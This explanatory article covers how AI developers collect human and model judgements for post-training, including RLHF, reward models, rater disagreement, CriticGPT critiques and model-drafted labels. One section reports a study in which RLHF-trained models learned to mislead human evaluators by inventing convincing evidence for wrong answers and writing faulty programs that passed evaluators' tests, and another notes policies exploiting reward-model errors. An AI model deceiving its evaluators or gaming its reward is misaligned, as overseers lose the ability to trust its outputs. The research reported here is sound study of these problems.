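# How AI developers use models to label data and score outputs in post-training

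## How post-training turns judgements into training signals

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of text taken mostly from the web. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". After pretraining alone, Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush's name and then drifts into other politicians and scraps of calendar text, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, the same model after post-training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

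Web text does not mark one of those answers as better, so someone has to make that judgement and put it in a form that a training program can use. In the early years of the method, people made almost all of these judgements without help. Now models help them, check their work, or judge in their place.

### The steps

Most current recipes build on one that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe in detail. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them.

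The next step is to collect preference labels. Each label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 labelled pairs. This step used about 33,000 prompts. Judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, so raters can pick out a good answer that they could not have written.

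OpenAI then used the labels to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, usually called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

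Without a brake, the policy would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The quantity it maximises therefore includes a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability of that response under the current policy, and π₀ is its probability under the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. If a response has become ten times as probable as at the start, 2.3β is subtracted from its score. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

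Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this recipe to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The recipe is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is slightly misleading. Even in 2022, a reward model scored the responses during reinforcement learning, and the contractors' preferences reached the policy only through that model, which was trained to imitate them.

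Later methods combine these parts differently. Direct preference optimisation (2023) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Tülu 3 (2024) was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, most of them generated by other models, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

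### From a comparison to a score

A choice between two responses is not yet a number, and reinforcement learning needs one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that response a beats response b as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If the reward model scores response a at 1.8 and response b at 0.7, the difference is 1.1. The model then predicts that three in four raters would choose a, because 1/(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

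Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit the raters' choices. For each labelled pair, the program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and changes the model to reduce it. If the model gave a 0.75 probability to the rater choosing a, the loss is 0.29 if the rater chose a and 1.39 if the rater chose b. A choice of b pulls the two scores together three times as hard as a choice of a pushes them apart, so if three in four raters choose a, these adjustments balance at a score difference of 1.1. The difference therefore comes to reflect the share of raters who chose a rather than how much better a is.

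The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes a single scale for all responses. Lambert doubts that preferences fit such a scale, because accuracy, tone, length and taste all go into one number, choices shift with the framing of the question, and preferences can run in a circle (a over b, b over c, c over a) that no set of scores can reproduce.

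### Where a program can give the reward

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward. Such a program takes almost no compute and returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a learned reward model, by contrast, is an approximation, and that a policy can exploit its errors. However, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a verification procedure may also accept an output that does not meet the intended requirement.

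Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, showed how far these rewards can go. They took a pretrained model and, with no supervised fine-tuning at all, rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and during training its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It was also hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a system's general-purpose answers with a baseline's, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the comparisons. Its successor R1 won 87.6%, after further stages that added non-reasoning data and a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. (That improvement is itself a model's verdict.)

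No single test separates right from wrong in essays, advice or tone. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) makes this point about open-ended tasks in general: many quite different responses can be good, and a response can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but badly presented. A program can check some features, such as length or a required format, but a letter of condolence may pass every such check and still be cold.

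Developers therefore combine sources of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes programs that check logic, code and instruction-following. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model's developers used a generative reward model, a model grader that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or choice. Developers can also use a rubric, a list of criteria. The grader scores each criterion separately and combines the scores into one reward.

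### How far raters agree

When no program can check an answer, the training signal is only as good as the judge, and people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's contractors chose the same response in 72.6% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. A separate group of contractors, who produced no training data, agreed in 77.3%. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

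The highest accuracy a predictor can reach against a single rater's choices is somewhat above 72.6%, the rate at which two raters agree. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A predictor that always picked the more popular response would match a single rater about 84% of the time, or less if some pairs are harder than others. The remaining mismatches would be counted as the predictor's errors even though they came from disagreement among raters.

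Expert raters also disagree. HealthBench, a medical test for language models, includes 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether a response met a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so removing a few bad raters would hardly help. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. This is partly because the measure of quality came from the same votes, but a weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own votes from the measure. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, while unsettled medical knowledge made no difference.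 But these two problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most disagreement remained unexplained.

Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one dataset, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the matched pairs. In the other, the less consistent raters also judged prompts less harmful, and excluding those raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whether excluding them produces a better reward model is untested. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons probably reflect stable preferences when there is a clear difference in quality.

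Forcing annotators to choose one response can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses each won a majority, and a label that names only one winner would omit the others. Much of this figure reflects leniency, since participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptances at that rate would produce about 80%. The result still shows that a response that isn't chosen isn't necessarily bad.

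A single preference label records only that one person picked one response over another on one occasion. The label is the same whether the rejected response was dangerous or just too long, and whether the rater had a strong preference or none.

### From unaided rating to a model judging alone

Human labels are also expensive. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that a human label costs roughly $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. Developers have brought models into the work in stages, and one request for medical advice can illustrate each stage.

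A user who takes a daily blood pressure tablet asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The policy writes two responses. Response A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure tablets, and it asks which tablet the user takes. Response B is shorter and friendlier and promises that a few days at the normal dose will be fine.

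In unaided rating, a person reads both responses and chooses A without help from a model. The developer stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice.

A critique model could help the same rater by pointing out, before the choice, that B ignores the interaction between the two drugs, which the rater may not have known about. The rater still makes the choice, and the stored label looks the same as one made without help, whether or not the critique is attached.

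In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label or drafts an ideal response to the user, and the rater accepts or corrects it instead of starting from scratch. The developer stores the final version. Unless the developer also stores the model's suggestions, nobody can later tell how many the rater accepted unchanged.

A model can also check labels after people have assigned them. If a tired rater makes a mistake, for example, the model can flag the label as doubtful so that a second rater reviews it. Developers also measure raters' accuracy by mixing in gold tasks, which are items whose correct label they already know. People make the judgements in this setup, and the developer stores their labels, the model's flags and each rater's record on the gold tasks.

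When people and models share the labelling, developers have to decide which of them labels each prompt. A routing rule might send a question about ibuprofen to a physician and a request to shorten an email to a model. The dataset then contains both kinds of label, so it needs a field that records whether each label came from a person or a model.

In the most automated arrangement, called AI feedback, a model judges alone. The model compares A and B, sometimes using a written principle about safety, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and the developer stores its choice as a preference label. Alternatively, a model grader scores each response during reinforcement learning. The training update uses the score directly, so the developer doesn't need to store a label. People still write the principles or criteria and choose the grader, but they don't read the answer about ibuprofen.

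A developer can use several of these arrangements at once. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that models now write most of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, while leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. An outsider could hardly tell from the data which arrangement produced them, because nearly all of the arrangements can leave the same record, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

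Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias. If a grader wrongly favours short, friendly answers, it will repeat that mistake however many labels it produces. The rule seems to understate human bias, since the inconsistent raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied erred mostly towards leniency about harm.

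### Training signals and benchmark tests

Each of these arrangements produces a signal that is used to change the model. Benchmark testing uses many of the same tools, but only to measure a finished model. The same grader and criteria can serve both purposes. A wrong benchmark grade misinforms whoever reads the result, while a wrong reward during training makes the wrong behaviour more likely.

If the same people supply the training labels and judge the final test, a good result shows that the policy has fitted their judgements, quirks included, but leaves open whether those judgements capture what the developer cares about. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and brought in a separate group of contractors partly to avoid this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier study of the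 same method, also warned about using the same raters for training labels and tests. The same problem arises when a model grader supplies the reward in training and then scores the final test.

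## Human raters who see a model's critique

Training a policy on human approval can teach it to win approval without making its answers better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a set of tests. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

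After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and 6.0 or 9.4 points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely rose. The change is clearest on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

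The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programs came from tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on tests of that kind. When they rewarded full correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often. The problem was a reward that missed the same errors the evaluators missed, and a reward model trained on ratings from unaided people can miss them too.

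### The person keeps the decision

Critique-assisted labelling is meant to address raters' blind spots before they reach the reward model. The model only points out possible faults, but the rater decides on the label and can accept or ignore each comment. If the model also proposed a label, this would be pre-labelling.

Checking a fault that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it, and this method relies on that difference. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested it at OpenAI with summaries of short texts, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Labellers who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than labellers without help. In summaries that people had written to mislead, assisted labellers found the planted flaw 50% more often. Most of the flaws that assisted labellers listed came directly from the model's critiques. The model was also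 trained to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so a separate score was needed to show whether a summary was likely to have a flaw.

### How OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that criticises code written by ChatGPT. Training it required many programs with known bugs. Contractors inserted these bugs themselves, because many ordinary ChatGPT answers had no serious fault and contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of those answers was better.

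In one example, a correct function makes a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to repeat a single list n times, so that editing one entry changes them all. The contractor then describes the bug as if reviewing a colleague's work, and tests the bug on an existing critic model. The bug was supposed to be subtle enough for that model to miss it in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.

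The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. Knowing the bug made it easy to see which critiques had caught it. Training then followed the usual method, with a reward model built from the rankings. When the finished critic was in use, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it commented on, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, which caught more bugs but raised more false alarms.

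For comparison, contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Those who got help from CriticGPT found its comments already filled in on the form. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones. Giving people a draft in this way creates a risk that they settle for what is already there.

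CriticGPT and a plain ChatGPT model asked to write critiques both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people's short reviews, then to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

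CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people working alone. Even a useful critique could mix good and bad comments. For example, one program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly identified that a file in a different folder whose name also began with "safedir" would pass the check. But it also overstated several minor issues, including that the program opened files only for reading.

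On bugs that occurred in real ChatGPT output, people working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and they invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. They contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's output.

### What the 63% and 60% figures measure

Two percentages from this work are widely cited, and one of them refers to two different comparisons. All the comparisons used real ChatGPT bugs that an earlier rater had caught. A contractor compared critiques of the same code, and each percentage is the share of comparisons that one source of critiques won, with a tie counted as half a win.

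| Critiques compared | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against an unaided person | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone against ChatGPT alone | 62.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that contractors preferred the critic's critiques to a person's 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement published with the paper, also gives a figure of 63%, but for the critic against ChatGPT. Contractors preferred critiques from a person with the critic's help to those from a person without it 60% of the time. OpenAI summarised this last result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time, which a reader could easily take for a gain in accuracy. All three figures measure preference, not the share of bugs found or of correct labels, and 50% would mean that contractors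 had no preference between the two sources.

Against the same opponent, the critic alone won slightly more often than the critic with a person, although the margins of error overlap. The table therefore provides no evidence that adding a person made the critic's output more persuasive. A human rater had also already noticed the bugs in this comparison. The inserted bugs were harder for people, but they were artificial, and McAleese and colleagues note that their distribution was quite different from that of a model's natural errors.

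### What a critique does to the label

OpenAI's main experiments scored critiques, but a reward model is trained on preference labels. McAleese and colleagues assumed that a rater who catches more bugs will give better labels. Two smaller experiments in the same paper came closer to testing that assumption.

In one experiment, researchers ran a critic model on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic claimed a fault, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Critiques clearly change the ratings people give, but the two figures are not quite comparable because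 the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a fault. Nobody established that the lower ratings were right, either.

The task in the other experiment did have a right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the good one without running any code. This is close to ordinary preference labeling, and it was the paper's direct test of whether critiques help people choose the correct response. The critiques gave no significant help, though the critic was an early version without the search procedure, and finding solutions to such hard problems had taken far more computing than writing the critiques.

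Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later measured label accuracy on a larger scale in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, and compared the answers with labels from high-quality raters. The workers could use a fact-checking model that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

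On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant overall improvement. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A critique like CriticGPT's probably resembles the reasoning more than the evidence alone, because a comment that a line of code is insecure already contains a conclusion.

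The gain did not last when Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy across the whole test had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, showing workers evidence no longer helped, and showing them its full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help at all. A developer would therefore have to keep checking whether assistance still helps as its raters improve.

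Warning raters that a model makes mistakes may not stop them from trusting its wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. In one study, participants read GPT-4's answers and then researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another study, some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Raters who read a critique must also decide when to believe the model, although these forms of help are not strictly critiques.

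Judgments about tone or taste, unlike those about bugs or facts, usually can't be checked against a correct label. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and a critique is a strong cue. A rater who had no opinion about an answer's informality may form one by reading a complaint about it.

### From the label to the reward model

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did not train a reward model for ChatGPT on labels given with critiques, or compare policies trained with and without them. They call the policy comparison the ideal test but say it was too expensive. They also say better critiques might not produce a better policy, because a critic can remove some human biases and add new, consistent ones.

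A hypothetical case shows why consistency matters. Suppose raters would split evenly between two programs, one of which uses a particular library. The critic wrongly calls the library unsafe, and a fifth of the raters who would have chosen that program switch. The split is now 60 to 40, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model learns a score penalty of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for using a good library. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias. Measuring agreement among raters would not reveal it either, and agreement might even rise, because they all read the same complaint.

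The best balance between missed bugs and invented ones is also unknown. Developers can adjust the balance through the bonus in CriticGPT's search, but to find the best setting they would need a separate round of labelling and training for each one they tried.

### What developers have said since

In its June 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline. Since then, no developer appears to have published an account of critique-assisted labelling in production.

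Google DeepMind has discussed the idea only as research. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Bridgers (2024) described experiments on how much raters trust an assistant. The later study by Jain and colleagues reports results from recruited online workers.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". This is OpenAI's clearest later remark about CriticGPT, which Maja Trębacz had worked on. The remark comes in a discussion of code review for software developers, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's raters ever used such a critic. The newer critic described in the paper can search a whole codebase and run programs, and it reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Its comments go to the developers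 responsible for the code, who change it in response to 52.7% of them.

For training models to write code, Trębacz and colleagues describe automated checks instead. They say a reviewer built for people must avoid false alarms, because each one wastes somebody's time, while a reward model used in training can be over-sensitive. This is consistent with a move to model graders that need no human rater. CriticGPT's results gave some reason for that move, since human raters added little beyond filtering out invented bugs.

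Raters may also have been unable to do that filtering well on harder code. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the new reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had herself dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that the model was right. The method loses much of its advantage if checking a critique takes an hour.

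Commercial secrecy could also explain the lack of published accounts, because companies that treat preference data as a competitive advantage have little reason to describe how they collect it. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements, so human labels had not disappeared from the company's training. In the case of code, the best-supported explanation is a switch to automated checks, but for other kinds of labels the lack of accounts is weak evidence that raters work without critiques.

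## Annotators who correct a model's draft

In pre-labelling, the model drafts the label, score or text, whereas a critique only points out possible faults. For the two answers about ibuprofen, the rater would open the task and find A already marked as the better response. Agreeing takes one click, so pre-labelling can be fast, but the same click can let a mistake in the draft into the data.

Some vendors use narrower terms. *Model-assisted labeling*, a guide from the data-labelling software company Voxel51, uses "pre-labelling" only for drafts that a model prepares in a batch before people start, and "model-assisted" for suggestions that appear while they work. The same risks apply in both cases, because the annotator sees the model's answer before choosing a final one.

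### From the draft to the finished dataset

On Labelbox, a commercial labelling platform, the customer picks a ready-made model or supplies one, and the model labels the data. The customer then decides which labels a person should check. One way is to have people check only the labels to which the model gives a confidence score below a set threshold. In a tutorial from Clarifai, another platform, a model draws boxes around cats and dogs in photographs. Boxes that score above the threshold become labels automatically, and the rest wait for review.

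Annotators open the waiting items and accept, edit or reject each draft. Labellerr gives them a slider that shows or hides drafts by confidence, so they can quickly accept those with the highest confidence and spend longer on the others. Voxel51's *Step 5* recommends that, before export, teams check a random sample of approved labels and write down the thresholds and any systematic mistakes. The approved labels then go into the dataset. Some teams also keep a history of each label, as in *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which describes a dataset for training robots and records where each label came from, whether a person reviewed it and what they corrected.

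The threshold determines how many errors enter the data unread. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a database of battery tests, gives the remaining error as

risk(τ) × cov(τ)

where cov(τ) is the share of drafts that the system accepts automatically at threshold τ, and risk(τ) is the error rate among them. If the system accepts 70% of drafts and 4% of those are wrong, 2.8% of the whole dataset is wrong. The formula assumes that reviewers get everything else right, which is generous.

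### Drafted answers, ratings and rubrics

In language-model work, the draft is often a complete response. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of model-written texts edited by experts, describes a typical procedure. The editor reads the prompt and the response, judges whether the response is relevant, checks its facts, corrects errors and style, and proofreads the result. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of the text. Editors could skip a response that needed no changes or too many.

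*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used edited responses to train Llama 3. Annotators compared two responses from different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one, on a four-level scale. They could then improve the preferred response by editing it or by giving the model feedback. For some prompts, this produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings.

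If both responses are mediocre, an annotator can edit one to give the reward model an example of a good response, which choosing between them would not provide. The edited response may also differ from the original in only a few places, which makes it clearer what the annotator wanted. But ranking the edited response highest is only correct if the edit was an improvement.

In conversations where Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, annotators chose the better of two versions of each message, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from that message. Meta first trained the model on tool-use examples from earlier versions of Llama 3, so that annotators would have fewer edits to make.

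A draft can also be a rating with reasons, as with the fact-checker Jain and colleagues tested. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. Wrong verdicts significantly misled workers when shown with the reasoning or the confidence score, but not when shown alone.

Models can draft rubrics too. For the ibuprofen question, a model might propose criteria such as "warns about blood pressure" and "asks which tablet the user takes". A doctor would then remove bad criteria, add missing ones and adjust the weights. A mistake the doctor misses can do more harm than a mistake in a single label, because a grader will apply the rubric to every response to that prompt.

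### When a faster job is a worse one

An invented example shows what determines whether drafts help. Writing an answer from scratch takes 10 minutes, and 10% of the answers contain an error. Checking a draft takes 3 minutes. Annotators notice 70% of bad drafts, and fixing one takes 8 more minutes. Suppose also that every fix works and that nobody spoils a good draft. If a share b of the drafts is bad, then:

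average time = 3 + 0.7 × b × 8 minutes

share of answers left with an error = 0.3 × b

When 80% of the drafts are good, correcting them takes about 4.1 minutes per answer and leaves errors in 6% of answers, which is faster and more accurate than writing from scratch. When only 50% are good, it takes 5.8 minutes and leaves errors in 15% of answers, which is still faster than writing from scratch but less accurate. Accuracy falls below that of writing from scratch once more than a third of the drafts are bad.

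Timing the annotators doesn't reveal this. Even if every draft were bad, the job would take 8.6 minutes, because an annotator who misses an error also skips the repair. An annotator who noticed every error would need 11 minutes. Voxel51 warns that below a certain quality, drafts take more work to fix than starting again would. Careless checking can hide that drafts have fallen below that level, so a developer also needs to measure how good the drafts are and how many bad ones annotators catch.

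### What Meta measured

Meta has published detailed timings for its Segment Anything models (SAM), which outline objects in images. These outlines, called masks, are slow to draw by hand. In Meta's labelling system, which it calls a data engine, the model drafts masks, people correct them, and Meta retrains the model on the results, then repeats the process.

In *Segment Anything* (2023), the average time annotators spent per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the model improved, then returned to 34 seconds when they moved on to harder objects. A rising average therefore doesn't necessarily mean the drafts have become worse.

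*SAM 2* (2024) compared methods for labelling video in a controlled experiment. Annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame when they made each frame's mask separately with help from the first SAM. When SAM 2 carried the mask from one frame to the next and annotators corrected it where necessary, they took 4.5 seconds per frame and edited only 19% of frames. About 89% of these masks closely matched those from the slower method, but only 73% did for small objects. Meta still used the slower method for its test videos, because drafts from SAM 2 could have biased the test in that model's favour.

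Meta's SAM 3 model finds every object that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus". *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a data engine that divides the annotator's job into checking and correcting. A model drafts the masks, then one check accepts or rejects each mask and another looks for missing objects. People correct the images that fail the second check. At first, people also did both checks. Meta then used their decisions to train "AI verifiers", fine-tuned versions of its Llama 3.2 model, to do them.

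The published timings separate the effect of each change. They give the average number of seconds per phrase and image, for food and drink images on which Meta had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers:

| Method | All phrases | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working from scratch | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| Person correcting drafted masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| Drafts, with people doing separate checks and corrections | 50 | 207 | 30 |
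| Drafts, with AI verifiers and human corrections | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Giving people drafts to correct saved only 4 of the 90 seconds. Dividing the job saved another 36, and the AI verifiers saved 27 more. Most of the gain came from phrases naming objects that were not in the image, which made up 88.5% of the mix. Meta's claim that AI verifiers more than doubled the engine's throughput therefore mainly supports automated checking and provides little evidence about the value of drafts.

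Carion and colleagues conclude that all four methods produce labels of similar quality, because the verifiers were about as accurate as people. The verifiers agreed with the majority vote of other annotators in 77.7% of mask checks, compared with 75% for a single person, and in 81.1% of checks for missing objects, compared with 81.8%. These figures are indirect evidence about the quality of the finished masks. A training test gives the conclusion some support. When Meta mixed in its existing high-quality data, labels that only AI verifiers had cleaned eventually improved SAM 3 about as much as labels that people had checked and corrected. Without that data, the human-corrected labels had a clearer advantage.

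Annotators working on video took 40% longer when they started from drafts, at 3,221 seconds per phrase instead of 2,307. They also labelled 9% more objects, probably because the drafts drew their attention to things they would have missed.

### Speed in other tasks

Other groups report larger savings from drafted masks. *SurgSLOT* (2025), on surgical video, reports a rise from 3 masks a minute to 26. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) found a speed-up of about 60% in a matched test on 25 radar images of avalanches. However, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review, notes that one headline figure came from comparing measured times with an estimate for an older dataset, rather than from timing the same people with both methods.

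The time saved on text depends heavily on the task. In a small paired test in *AnnoABSA* (2026), model suggestions cut the time needed to label the opinions in a text by about 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that drafts cut the time needed to label the structure of spoken stories by about 65%. Those drafts were good, with an agreement score of 0.79 between model and human, compared with 0.87 between people.

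Drafts can also need much more correction, in which case they save little time. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers a difficult task in which annotators mark the situation that a word evokes and the roles of the people and things in it. Across a dozen documents, annotators left between 0% and 21% of the labels unchanged and edited more than half.

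### How closely annotators follow a draft

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, and some saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions saved no time, as annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

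Seeing GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed which labels annotators chose. Without the suggestions, only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed were chosen by a majority of annotators, compared with 81% to 87% when annotators could see them. Annotators applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 19 quotes instead of 4. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A developer who judges quality by agreement could mistake that increase for better work.

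Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a measure that penalizes missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the human labels. The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, because the themes were open to interpretation. Preference labels for tone or style are also open to interpretation, so a developer who has annotators correct a model's draft labels may be recording the model's preferences as the annotators' own.

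In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with known answers. Participants believed that the figures came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted.

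With a catch rate that low, annotators in the invented example would leave errors in about 14% of answers even if 80% of the drafts were good, compared with 10% when working from scratch. They would spend only 3.5 minutes on each answer. But everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so its results can't show how many of these mistakes unaided people would have made.

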